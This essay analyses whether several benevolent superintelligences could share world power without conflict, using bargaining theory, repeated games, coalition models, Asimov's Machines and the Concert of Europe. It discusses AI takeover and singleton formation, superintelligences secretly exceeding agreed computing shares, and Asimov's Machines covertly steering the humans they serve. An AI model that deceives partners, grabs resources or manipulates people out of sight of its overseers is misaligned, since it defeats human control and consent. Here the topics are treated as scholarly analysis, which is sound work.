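# Power-sharing among well-intentioned superintelligent actors: what holds it together and how it breaks down

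## Shared power, good intentions and the case for peace

Power-sharing among superintelligent actors is a hypothetical arrangement in which several agents, each far more capable than any human, divide control of the world between them. The agents could be AI systems, human minds copied into computers and enhanced, or organisations that rely on either. Conflict would be unsurprising if some of them were malicious or indifferent to everyone else. It is harder to say whether agents that all mean well could avoid fighting one another, even over centuries. Because no such actors exist, anyone who tries to answer this question must draw on other subjects, chiefly game theory and political scientists' work on war and alliances, but also research on conflict between AI systems and fiction.

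A well-intentioned actor wants outcomes that it believes are good for others as well as for itself. Such an actor may be wrong about what is good, and two of them may disagree.

### One power, several powers and ways to share

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can put down any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could resist would all qualify. In a multipolar world, several actors hold great power and none can dictate to all the others.

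A power-sharing arrangement is any stable division of control in such a world. It can take four forms, each with its own weakness. The actors may divide territory, each governing its own region, planet or stock of computers, but what happens on one side of a border affects the other. They may divide functions, so that one runs the energy supply and another the courts, but then whoever runs the energy supply can cut off power to the courts. They may decide jointly, with nothing important happening until all of them (or some agreed majority) consent, which can lead to deadlock. Or they may merge into a single successor that pursues a mixture of their aims, which leaves a singleton with no rivals.

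Whether a world has one power or several depends partly on how much its powerful actors disagree. Bostrom allows that if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, they would together count as one agency, and therefore as a singleton, even with no government over them. He says the same of a moral code whose followers favour one another, which makes it in outsiders' interest to join.

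### Grades of good intention

The mildest disagreements are between actors who have the same values but different information, like two doctors who both want the patient to live but have read different test results. Having the same values here means ranking possible worlds in the same order, regardless of who is in charge of them. Two actors who each want to be the one who saves the world rank worlds quite differently, even though they describe their aims in the same words. Actors with the same values have no reason to lie to each other, and sharing what they know should end most of their disputes, though they may get in each other's way until they do.

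Other actors have benevolent but different values. One might put liberty first, and another the relief of suffering. Each would welcome much of what the other does with power but would do some of it differently. This gives them something to bargain over, and so gives each a reason to misrepresent how strong it is and how much it cares about the outcome.

A further case is loyalty to different decent principals, the people or bodies on whose behalf the actors act. One AI system might serve the people of one country, and another the people of its neighbour. Neither wishes anybody harm, but each would think it wrong to give away what its client is owed, as would honest lawyers on opposite sides of a divorce. Such an actor may see that the other side's claim is just and still not be free to concede it.

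### Why a peaceful bargain exists

The best reason to expect peace among such actors is that war is costly, which is true whether or not they are good. The political scientist James Fearon started from this fact in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Whatever settlement a war ends in, both sides would have done better to adopt it without fighting, and they know this beforehand. The question is therefore what prevents them from finding a deal in advance.

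In his model, two states, A and B, dispute something divisible with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p* and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A *c*<sub>A</sub> and B *c*<sub>B</sub>. A therefore expects *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from war, and B expects 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. Any share for A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> leaves both better off than fighting. This interval is the bargaining range, the set of divisions that every party prefers to war.

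Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would destroy value worth 0.1 to each side. A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, so it prefers any share above 0.5. B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it prefers any division that leaves A less than 0.7. Both sides therefore prefer any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. The width of this range, 0.2, is the total value war would destroy, so war's wastefulness leaves room for a deal. A's greater strength affects the terms of the deal but not whether one is possible, and the terms need not be fair.

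Fearon makes three assumptions and thinks none of them very strong. The first is that there is some true probability that A would win, even if the parties estimate it differently. The second is that the parties do not like gambling, so half the prize is worth at least as much to them as an even chance of all or nothing. The third is that the prize is divisible. The second assumption is plausible for human leaders, since those who gamble with their states tend to lose them, but it might not hold for superintelligent reformers. Suppose both parties value a share *x* at *x*², so that a world half put right is worth only a quarter of a world put right entirely. With the same odds and costs, A would then refuse any share below about 0.71, and B would refuse any division that gave A more than about 0.45, so no split would satisfy both. They could still avoid the costs of war by drawing lots, with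 a 0.6 chance for A, provided the loser could be relied on to accept the result.

### What good intentions add

So far A and B could be perfectly selfish. We can represent goodwill by value overlap, *v*, which is how much an actor values a world run by the other, as a fraction of how much it values a world it runs itself. An actor places no value on a world run by the other when *v* = 0, and values both worlds equally when *v* = 1.

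Fearon already leaves a place for this. The costs in his model are costs relative to the stakes, and he remarks that two states with little to gain from beating each other would have large costs in this sense even if a war did little damage. Value overlap shrinks the stakes. What A gains by ruling in B's place is no longer 1 but 1 − *v*, so a given amount of damage weighs more against it, and the bargaining range widens to run from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>/(1 − *v*) to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>/(1 − *v*), within the limits of 0 and 1. With the odds and costs as before, the figures come out like this:

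| Value overlap (*v*) | A's payoff from fighting | A's payoff from yielding everything | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.2 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.90 | any share at all |

In the last row, A would rather surrender than fight, even though it is the stronger party. If A fights, it gets a world worth 1 with probability 0.6 and B's world, worth 0.9, with probability 0.4, and it loses 0.1 to the war, for an expected value of 0.60 + 0.36 − 0.10 = 0.86. If it hands B the whole world without fighting, it gets 0.90. With these numbers, A prefers surrender once *v* passes about 0.83, and B, which is less likely to win a war, prefers it once *v* passes 0.75.

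This strong result rests on some convenient simplifications. It assumes that the value of a share rises in proportion to its size, and that the loss from war is the same 0.1 however alike the two sides are. More important, *v* is A's own judgement of what B will do with power, possibly for ever. If A comes to believe that B is about to do something monstrous out of kindness, *v* may be close to zero even though both mean well. Nothing in the calculation stops B from exploiting A's goodwill, either. If B knows that A prefers surrender to war, A has little bargaining power and has to hope that B is benevolent enough not to demand everything.

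### How bargaining fails

If a deal always exists, rational parties who fight must have failed to find or trust one. Fearon gives three possible reasons: private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes.

Private information prevents agreement because the parties have an incentive to misrepresent it. Each knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each gets better terms by seeming stronger and more determined than it is. Suppose A believes it has a 0.6 chance of winning, while B puts its own chance at 0.7. A wants at least 0.5 of the prize and B at least 0.6, which adds up to more than the whole. Fearon argues that rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so a gap like this one has to come from something only one side knows. The two sides could close the gap by talking if they could believe each other.

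Goodwill helps here in two ways. Actors who share the same values have no motive to bluff. Where their values only overlap, the wider bargaining range lets them misjudge their chances considerably and still reach a deal. At *v* = 0.5, the same two over-optimistic parties would settle for 0.4 and 0.5, which leaves room for agreement. At *v* = 0.9, neither would prefer fighting to yielding even if both were certain of victory.

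A commitment problem arises when a deal that would benefit everyone fails because someone will later have reason to break it. Fearon counts preventive war as a commitment problem, in which a declining power attacks because the rising one cannot commit to restraint once it is strong. Shifts in relative power make commitment problems the hardest of the causes to resolve.

He is sceptical about indivisible stakes. A throne cannot go to two princes, but disputes usually involve many issues, and a party that gives way on one can be compensated on another. Rulers used to buy, sell and partition land, and Mafia families seem to have avoided destructive wars among themselves by holding lotteries for construction contracts. Powell (2006) went further and showed that the bargaining range is not empty even when the stakes are indivisible. The remaining worry is that the loser of a lottery may not honour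 it, which is again a commitment problem. Benevolent superintelligences might well face an indivisible issue, such as whether anyone may create a certain kind of mind anywhere, but they would have plenty of other things to trade against it.

The lecture notes *The Causes of War* add the costs of peace to the list. Guarding an arrangement takes weapons, inspectors and attention, and if this costs more than a war would, the range closes. In the running example, that happens when each side has to spend more than 0.1 on guarding. Overlap does not reopen the range, because it magnifies the costs of guarding and war equally. But an actor with *v* = 0.9 can yield instead, which leaves nothing to guard.

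The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein doubt that bargaining would prevent conflict between AI systems. In a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, they argue that a leading AI and a laggard would face both commitment problems and private information. The laggard would gain nothing from making concessions, they say, because the leader would still stand to benefit from attacking afterward. They make an exception for systems with a built-in drive to tell the truth and keep bargains, but say that such systems would not be maximizers of expected utility. That last claim seems wrong, or at least hasty, because an agent can maximize expected utility while placing a high value on keeping its word.

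The exception matters more than the remark about utility. It covers a well-intentioned actor only if that actor's goodwill includes honesty. An actor that cares only about good outcomes will break a promise whenever it thinks doing so would do enough good, and the others know that. Overlap also offers some protection. Suppose a leader holds half the world and is certain to win a war, but would lose 0.1 in the fighting. Attacking would give it 0.9, and keeping the split would give it 0.5 + 0.5*v*. If *v* is above 0.8, it has no reason to attack, even if it has made no promise.

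### From a bargain to a lasting arrangement

A split inside the bargaining range is better for everyone than open war, but a party might still not keep to it. It could, for example, sign, hide part of its resources and wait. The actors therefore need an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. Such an arrangement is self-enforcing, meaning that every party prefers keeping it to breaking it even without an outside authority. States have courts and police to hold their citizens to contracts, but the most powerful actors have no authority above them, so an arrangement among them must either enforce itself or include building something that can enforce it.

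Even a self-enforcing arrangement can fail, because conditions change and actors make mistakes. An arrangement breaks down when power is no longer really shared, whether through war, one party's takeover, or slow erosion of the rules until they no longer bind anyone. The yearly risk of breakdown is the probability that an arrangement still in place at the start of a year breaks down during that year.

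A small yearly risk of breakdown becomes large over time. If a power-sharing arrangement has a constant 1% chance of breaking down each year, its chance of lasting a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.1% raises that to about 90%, but the arrangement's chance of lasting a thousand years is still only about 37%. Any constant risk, however small, eventually leads to breakdown. Even a year may be long for agents that think much faster than people, since they could have many disputes in a single year.

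Lasting peace therefore requires the yearly risk of breakdown to fall fast enough that the risks, added up over an endless future, come to a finite total. Suppose the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every fifty years. About 58% of arrangements then survive the first century, and about 48% never break down. If the risk instead falls more slowly, from one in 100 in the first year to one in 101 in the second, one in 102 in the third, and so on, the yearly risks then have no finite total. About half of the arrangements fail within a century, about nine in ten within a millennium, and eventually all of them.

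Anyone inferring such a trend from experience would have to be careful, because the average risk can fall without any arrangement becoming safer. Suppose half of all arrangements carry a constant risk of 2% a year and half carry 0.1%. The average risk in the first year is about 1%. After a century, most of the riskier arrangements have failed, and the average among the survivors is about a third of 1%. A long peace may only show that the arrangement was sturdy from the start.

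### Asimov's four Machines

Fiction has a well-known example in which shared power works. "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), is set in 2052, when four computers called the Machines run the world's economy, one for each Region. War, unemployment and famine have ended. Then small faults appear. World Steel produces twenty thousand tons too much, and a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, suspects that an anti-Machine group, the Society for Humanity, is disobeying instructions to discredit the Machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin argues that the faults must be deliberate, because the Machines foresee disobedience and correct for it. She concludes that they are easing members of the Society out of positions where they could do harm. When Byerley's people asked a Machine about the discrepancy,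 it answered only that "The matter admits of no explanation."

The four Machines share power by territory, with no trace of conflict among them. This peace depends on several assumptions. All the Machines obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm, and according to Calvin they have all extended it from the single human being to humanity. They therefore have the same values, and none is loyal to its own Region. If the European Region's Vice-Co-ordinator is right, its Machine finds that Europe does best as an economic appendage of the North. The Machine seems to accept this, though one devoted to Europeans in particular might not have.

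The Machines also have nothing to hide from each other, and they don't fear deception because they reject false data, which don't fit with everything else they know. Each assumes in its calculations that the other three are perfect, so none has to guard against the others. But as Calvin points out, a fault in any one Machine would spread to the rest. No Machine tries to outgrow the others. Asimov shows no negotiation between them, and they don't need any. Under Bostrom's broad definition, the four Machines together are a singleton.

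A story like this can show that certain assumptions are consistent with one another, and it can reveal one that an abstract argument leaves unstated, such as the Machines' blind trust in each other. It can also show a drawback of the arrangement, which is that the Machines keep the peace among themselves partly by steering the people they serve, who have no say in it and do not know. But the story is not evidence of how likely any of this is, because the author chose the outcome and could have chosen another by changing a paragraph. Even within the story the harmony is conjecture, as Calvin admits when Byerley objects that she is guessing.

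### One power or many

People disagree about whether having several superintelligent powers is desirable. Bostrom sets out a case for having only one, a singleton, because it could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. These include arms races, which are costly even when nobody fights; a rush to colonise space that uses up its resources; extreme inequality; and evolutionary pressures with terrible results. He weighs this against the danger that the singleton turns out bad. When one state among many goes wrong, others can overtake it, its people can leave, and better-run neighbours can serve as a model. A bad singleton would lack these remedies because there would be no other states.

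Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many superintelligences to one. Suppose that any new superintelligence has a one in ten chance of sharing humanity's values. Humanity would have only that one chance with a single winner, but in a large population about a tenth of the superintelligences would advocate for humanity, and small parties can have influence in coalitions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that long wars among the superintelligences could make humans civilian casualties, and that a single superintelligence would be preferable if such wars were likely enough.

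Their argument depends on how much a partial success is worth. Suppose two actors each have an independent 10% chance of being badly mistaken about what is good. If one of them rules alone, there is a 10% chance that the whole world is badly run. If they share it equally, that chance falls to 1%, but there is an 18% chance that half the world is badly run. On average, a tenth of the world is badly run in either case. The lower risk of total loss is worth having if a sound actor can survive beside a mistaken one or persuade it to change. It is worth less if the two actors had similar training and are likely to make the same mistakes. Sharing also carries a risk of breakdown, which is high at 1% a year.

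In a December 2025 talk in San Diego, the researcher Beren Millidge distinguished two futures, which he called AI monotheism and AI polytheism. Under monotheism, one system outgrows the rest and the outcome depends on whether its values are good. Under polytheism, many systems compete in some sort of equilibrium. He thinks they could cooperate far better than humans do, since they could exchange thoughts directly and inspect one another's minds. A reader of the transcript objected that trust and affection among machines need not include people. Outsiders may likewise get little from any peace between great powers. Millidge himself suspects that the many systems may drift back into one, because he sees no way out of a singleton once it exists, which makes that outcome more probable over time. Bostrom also thinks that a singleton is more likely than not to form, and that it might then last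 forever.

If that is right, power-sharing has to hold in every period, because a singleton has to arise only once to end it. Millidge thinks cooperation among many actors depends on roughly equal power, gains from dealing with one another, good communication, some way to catch cheats, and a memory of who did what. Memory and reputation don't help actors who deal with each other only once. Millidge also wants the actors to be a little short of computing power, so that they follow rules like "do not steal" instead of recalculating each day whether betrayal would benefit them.

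## Cooperation sustained by repeated dealings

Actors that expect to meet again have something to lose by cheating now, because the others can stop cooperating later. Actors that share a world would deal with one another constantly, over matters such as energy, computing power and territory. The risk of losing future cooperation could hold an agreement together without an outside enforcer.

Well-intentioned actors can still be tempted to cheat. Suppose two superintelligences have agreed that each will run half of the world's computers. One of them could secretly run more and use the extra capacity to cure diseases among the people it serves.

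### What makes cheating unprofitable

Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every period, each of two actors either cooperates, by keeping the agreement, or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets a payoff *R*. If only one cheats, the cheater gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*. If both cheat, each gets *P*. Let *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0. An actor that considers only the present period then does better by cheating, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Two such actors both cheat, and each gets 1 when it could have had 3.

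An actor that looks further ahead has to weigh later payoffs as well. Its discount factor, δ, is the weight it gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's, between 0 and 1. Suppose both actors follow a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until somebody cheats, then cheat for ever. Continued cooperation is worth *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). Cheating brings *T* once and *P* in every later period. Cooperation is at least as good when

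*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the payoffs above, this is 2/4, or 0.5, so an actor that cares at least half as much about the next period as about this one gains nothing by cheating.

The discount factor reflects both an actor's patience and the chance that the dealings continue, so an actor that expects the arrangement to collapse soon has little reason to honour it now. A period is the time the others need to discover a breach and respond. If cheating stays hidden for *k* periods, the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 0.5. For an actor with a discount factor of 0.97 a year, the threat of punishment works if discovery comes within 22 years but not if it takes 23. Fast thinkers might be harder to deter. An actor that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, and is just as impatient by its own clock, would not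 be deterred by a punishment more than about eight days away.

The threat also fails if everyone knows which period will be the last. No punishment can follow a breach in that period, so both actors will cheat in it. Neither then has anything to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first. Finally, the victim has to survive to punish the cheat, so an actor that can take over the whole world with its first breach never faces punishment.

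### A theorem that permits almost everything

The general result is known as the folk theorem. In Povey's version, from *Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment* (2020), sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than its min-max payoff. This is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player that responds as well as it can. In the game above, that payoff is 1, because a player can always cheat.

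Full cooperation is therefore possible, but so are many worse outcomes. Suppose A cheats in three of every five periods and B never cheats. A then averages 4.2 per period and B averages 1.2. If any departure from this pattern triggers permanent mutual cheating, a patient B will accept it, because 1.2 is more than the 1 B would get from mutual cheating. Mutual cheating in every period is also an equilibrium, however patient the actors are.

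This is a serious weakness for predicting what superintelligent actors would do. Patience makes a good arrangement possible but doesn't make it likely. Well-meaning actors who can talk beforehand would presumably avoid the outcomes that are bad for everybody. They might still disagree about which of the better ones to choose, and once they settle on an unfair one, neither can abandon it unilaterally without ending up worse off.

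### Goodwill and the will to punish

One might expect benevolent actors to cooperate more easily than selfish ones. They are less tempted to cheat, but they are also less willing to punish. Alger and Weibull work out the balance in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (2017). Suppose each actor adds to its own payoff a fraction α of the other's. In this game α is the same as the value overlap *v*, since an actor that gets nothing while the other takes 5 values the result at 5α. The payoffs then change as follows:

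| Weight on the other's payoff (α) | Both cooperate | Cheating a cooperator | Both cheat | Cooperating with a cheat | Does grim trigger work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Yes, if δ is at least 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 3.75 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | Yes, if δ is at least 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | No |
| 0.7 | 5.1 | 5 | 1.7 | 3.5 | No threat is needed |

A little goodwill helps sustain cooperation, and a great deal makes threats unnecessary, but a moderate amount can make the threat of retaliation not credible. At α = 0.5, cheating gains an actor only half a point, and a discount factor of about 0.14 would be enough to deter it if the victim were sure to retaliate. But the victim gets 2.5 by submitting and only 1.5 by retaliating, so it would not retaliate. Alger and Weibull use the same game with all the payoffs doubled, and show that grim trigger fails for any α between 1/4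 and 2/3, however patient the actors are.

Cooperation can still be sustained with a different punishment, in which the cheat makes amends by cooperating in every later period while the victim takes 5 each time. The cheat then gets 2.5 per period, and the required discount factor is 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. Both sides have reason to go through with this, because the victim gets 5 instead of 4.5 and the cheat gets 2.5 instead of the 1.5 it would get from a fight. Moderately benevolent actors would therefore do better to rely on restitution than on mutual harm. But each would rather the other yielded, so a determined cheat may keep cheating and wait for its victim to give way.

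Bernheim and Stark had raised the general problem in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (1988), where they argued that altruists struggle to enforce agreements because they are so reluctant to punish betrayal. They also constructed a game in which altruism makes cooperation harder even though the punishment is perfectly credible. Each of two people owns a good and decides how much of it to keep. Both need some of each good, and they do best by swapping halves. Without an agreement, selfish people keep 99% of what they own, the most the game allows, while people who give each other's payoff a weight of one ninth keep 90%. Life without the agreement is therefore much less bad for the altruists. By my calculation they would lose about 23% of their payoff if cooperation collapsed, against 55% for the selfish pair. The discount factor needed to sustain cooperation rises from about 0.25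 to about 0.33. (Alger and Weibull put the increase at 40%, but their formulas give about a third.)

In Povey's model, people on an island finish their beers one at a time, and each must either walk to the bin or throw the bottle into a neighbour's garden. The others can punish a litterer by throwing their own bottles into his garden. Povey finds that too much altruism generally makes a litter-free island impossible, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma enough of it solves the problem. The difference seems to arise because the temptation to litter varies. The walk to the bin is sometimes almost as unpleasant as a bottle in the garden, so anyone who cares even slightly less about neighbours than about himself will sometimes want to throw. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cheat always gains 2 and the victim always loses 3. Superintelligent actors would probably face temptations of every size, so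 Povey's result is the more worrying of the two. His remedy also has a drawback, because partly altruistic neighbours must themselves face punishment if they refuse to punish.

Experiments with people give this some support. Hwang and Bowles, in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (2012), cite one in which American students who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishing people who contributed little to a common fund, which is a small effect. People also punish out of anger, even with nothing to gain. In another experiment they cite, 60% of cooperators punished defectors in a game played only once. A superintelligence might have no such impulse, and its threats would then have to rest on calculation or on a commitment to carry them out. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand found that generous people cooperated more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when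 the payoffs ruled out a cooperative equilibrium, but that generosity made no visible difference when self-interest could already sustain cooperation.

Goodwill can also take the form of principle, as with Alger and Weibull's "moralists", who give some weight to what would happen if the other side acted as they do. With the payoffs used here, grim trigger fails for moralists at weights from 1/3 to 1/2, a narrower range than for actors who care about each other's welfare. Above 1/2, moralists cooperate without any threat. They may therefore be somewhat safer partners, though this depends on the payoffs and reverses in some games.

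### Punishing the innocent

So far we have assumed that the parties detect every breach and never mistake anything else for one. Green and Porter drop this assumption in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). They study cartels in which firms agree to restrict output to keep the price high but cannot see how much the others produce. Each firm sees only the market price, which falls if another firm overproduces but also if customers buy less. The firms therefore set a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

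In equilibrium no firm cheats, because it would gain no more by overproducing than it would lose by making a price war more likely. Price wars still break out when demand is low. Every firm can work out that the others have kept the agreement, but it still joins the price war. The wars are necessary because overproducing would be profitable if low prices had no consequences, and each firm joins because it gains nothing by holding back alone while the others compete. A benevolent actor might find it very hard to harm partners it believed to be innocent. But if it made an exception for them, it would remove the only deterrent to cheating.

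An unforgiving rule works badly when such mistakes occur. If monitoring produces a false alarm in 1% of periods, grim trigger ends cooperation after 100 periods on average, even if nobody cheats. More patient actors lose more from this. In the running example with selfish actors, the expected payoff is equivalent to about 2.8 per period with a discount factor of 0.9, but only about 1.2 with a discount factor of 0.999, barely better than never cooperating.

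Forgiving rules avoid this, but how forgiving they can be depends on how good the monitoring is. For example, selfish actors with a discount factor of 0.9 might respond to an alarm by punishing for a fixed time and then cooperating again. If a breach raises the chance of an alarm from 1% to 100%, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating, and the actors spend about 2% of their time in punishment. If a breach raises the chance to only 20%, they need ten periods, which take up about 9% of their time and lower the average payoff to 2.8. If it raises the chance to only 10%, even endless punishment would not deter cheating.

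Milder punishment does not always reduce total losses, either. *Green porter model and aps1986*, a 2010 blog post, quotes the economist Pearce, who prefers punishing severely on strong evidence to punishing mildly on weak evidence, because weak evidence is worse at telling good behaviour from bad. That advice suits firms, which can survive a severe price war, but it is less attractive for powers whose severest punishment might destroy much of what they share.

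Another option is tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. When two actors both follow it, a single misreading can leave them taking turns to cheat, with an average payoff of 2.5 each per round. Baumann notes in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that more generous versions can do better, because they stop one breach from leading to endless retaliation. But with these payoffs and very patient actors, a version that overlooks more than one breach in three makes occasional cheating profitable, because a breach gains 2 and the cheat loses 3 only when the other side retaliates.

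Easy communication can also weaken the threat of punishment. After a breach, both sides would often do better to forgive and start again, and if they know beforehand that they will agree to do so, the threat will not deter anyone.

Better monitoring would ease all these problems. Green and Porter observe that firms which divide a market by territory may never need a price war, because the others would quickly notice any poaching. The same may hold for superintelligent actors that divide the world into regions, as long as each can see dangerous breaches in the others' regions. A secret research programme might go unnoticed, though inspecting one another's code could help them detect it. Where there are more than two powers, several could also act together to punish a cheat.

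### The Concert of Europe

The closest historical case is the Concert of Europe. In November 1815, after the Napoleonic Wars, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia agreed to meet periodically to discuss their common interests and the peace of Europe. France joined them in 1818. No two of the five went to war with each other until March 1854, when Britain and France entered the Crimean War against Russia.

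They mostly monitored things that were hard to hide, such as borders, troop movements and revolutions. They watched France most closely. An allied army occupied part of the country, and the four powers' ambassadors in Paris met to monitor its government. The peace treaty limited the occupation to five years, but the allies ended it after three and let France into their meetings. Much like the forgiving rules above, this punishment had a fixed limit and let France return to cooperation.

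The powers consulted at congresses until 1822 and afterwards mainly through conferences of ambassadors, which dealt with matters such as the independence of Greece and Belgium. They generally expected one another not to change borders unilaterally. When Britain, France and Russia intervened in Greece, they promised in an 1827 treaty to seek no territory or exclusive advantage.

The regular congresses lapsed first, after Britain refused to help put down revolutions abroad. Unanimity weakened next. In 1840 the other four powers settled a conflict between the Ottoman sultan and his governor in Egypt without France, although France rejoined them the next year. In 1846 Austria annexed Kraków, which the 1815 settlement had made a free city, and ignored British and French protests. The powers' habit of consulting in a crisis lasted longer. As late as 1853, diplomats in Vienna drafted a compromise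 that Russia accepted, but the Ottoman government insisted on changes and Russia rejected them.

Historians dispute why the Concert declined. Some argue that it rested on fear of another general war, and that this fear faded as the generation of 1815 died or left office. The revolutions of 1848 then helped bring Louis-Napoleon to power in France, and he wanted to overturn the 1815 settlement. Sceptics reply that the Concert never restrained anyone much. They argue that the powers kept the peace while they had no quarrel worth a war, and stopped when Russian and British interests collided in the Ottoman Empire. Others blame misjudgement. Tsar Nicholas I mistakenly believed that he had an understanding with Britain and that Austria would support him because he had helped it crush the Hungarian revolt in 1849.

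These explanations have different implications for power-sharing. If fear faded, the threat of punishment stopped working as a deterrent. If the sceptics are right, the long peace is poor evidence that repeated dealings can restrain anyone, because there was little to restrain. If misjudgement was to blame, better information might have prevented the war. The war of 1854 is consistent with all three explanations, so we can't tell from it which is right.

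The analogy is also limited because none of the five powers could copy itself or destroy the others in a single surprise attack. And they were not benevolent towards everyone they affected. Austrian troops restored absolute monarchy in Naples in 1821, and French troops did the same in Spain in 1823. We also can't infer much about the yearly risk of breakdown from one peace of 38 years. An arrangement with a constant 1% risk of breakdown each year has about a 68% chance of lasting 38 years, but one with a 5% risk still has about a 14% chance.

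## The number of powers and their relative strength

A third power can help punish a cheat, but it can also join one rival to get rid of the other. Among three or more actors, the safety of each depends on what the others might do together, which depends on how many there are and how power is divided among them.

### Allies who would turn on each other

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006; final version 2008) models a ruling group, such as a military junta, with no outside authority to enforce promises between its members. Each member has a fixed amount of power. Any subgroup with more than half of the group's total power can expel the rest without loss to itself, and expulsion is final. The remaining members then face the same choice, and this repeats until no subgroup is both able and willing to expel anyone. Those left at the end divide the benefits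 of rule in proportion to their power, so every member wants to be among them and wants its partners to be weak. Members cannot bind themselves to spare an ally later, and they all foresee how each expulsion would lead to the next.

One finds the outcome by working up from the smallest groups. A single ruler is stable because nobody is left to expel. A larger group is stable if no smaller stable group within it holds more than half of the whole group's power. In a group of two, the stronger member holds more than half of the power and expels the weaker, so a pair is stable only if its members are exactly equal.

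Suppose three actors have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and call each by its power. The total is 12, so an expulsion needs more than 6, which any two actors have together but none has alone. If the 4 and the 5 expelled the 3, the 5 would have more than half of the remaining power and would expel the 4. The 4 foresees this and refuses. The 3 refuses to join either of the others for the same reason, so no pair forms and all three stay.

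Suppose an actor with a power of 10 joins the stable trio, whose combined power is 12. The newcomer has just under half of the new total of 22, so the trio expels it. No member would side with the newcomer instead, because it is stronger than any two of them combined and would expel its partners afterwards. If nobody joins but the member with a power of 5 grows to 8, that member has more than half of the new total of 15 and rules alone. Growth can therefore end a stable arrangement even if nobody's intentions change.

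Great strength can be a handicap in this model, and the arrival of even a weak newcomer can lead the others to expel the strongest member. If an actor with a power of 2 joins the original trio, the 2, the 3 and the 4 together have 9 of the total power of 14, and none of the three could dominate the other two. Each would get a larger share in this group than in any other stable group open to it. The 4, for example, would get 4/9, compared with 1/3 if it stayed with the 3 and the 5. The three therefore expel the 5. *The curse of wealth and power* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2004) likewise found, in a different model, that more powerful agents are not necessarily wealthier.

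A very strong actor might even want to weaken itself. In the earlier example, the actor with power 10 ends up with nothing. If it could cut its power to 3.5, it would form a stable group with the actors of power 3 and 4 and get a third of the benefits, and the group would expel the actor with power 5 instead. The strongest actor would have to disarm irreversibly and openly, because nobody would accept a partner that might have kept a hidden reserve.

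If the actors' powers are nearly but not exactly equal, groups of one, three, seven or fifteen are stable, while groups of two, four, five or six are not. A group of four is unstable because three of them can expel the fourth and then form a stable group. If the powers are exactly equal, the stable sizes are instead one, two, four and eight. A group of three is then unstable because two of them can expel the third, after which neither can expel the other. Such a small difference in power matters here only because the slightest majority is assumed to win with certainty and without losses, so peace probably would not depend on it in practice.

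In this model, the trio's stability also depends on patience. Suppose the actor with strength 4 invites the actor with strength 3 to help expel the actor with strength 5. The weakest actor would get 3/7 of the benefits instead of 1/4, until its partner expelled it too. With a discount factor of 0.97 a year, it should accept only if it expects the partnership to last at least 29 years. A less patient actor would accept a much shorter partnership, and the trio could collapse into rule by one.

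Human dictatorships show some of the same pattern. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on dictatorships, lists palace coups and the breakdown of a ruler's support coalition among the internal threats to the ruler. It also discusses why rulers give jobs that require competence to political loyalists. A preference for weak partners would be one reason, though there are others.

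### When wealth is power

Actors in that model cannot transfer power to each other, so a victorious pair cannot even out its strength. The economist James Jordan removed this restriction in *Pillage and property* (2006). Players divide a fixed amount of wealth, and any group can rob any less powerful group at no cost and with certain success. In his leading example, a group's power is its total wealth, so robbery makes the robbers stronger.

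*Spatial Pillage Game* (Jung, 2008) shows that the only divisions of wealth safe from robbery are those in which one player has everything or two players have half each. Jordan therefore uses a weaker test, called a stable set. This is a collection of divisions chosen so that no robbery can lead from one member to another. In addition, any division outside the collection can be turned into one inside it by a single robbery.

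When wealth is power, the only collection that passes is the set of all divisions in which every share is zero or one of the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. With three players, one may have everything, two may have half each, or one may have half and the others a quarter each. An equal split is included for four players but not for three.

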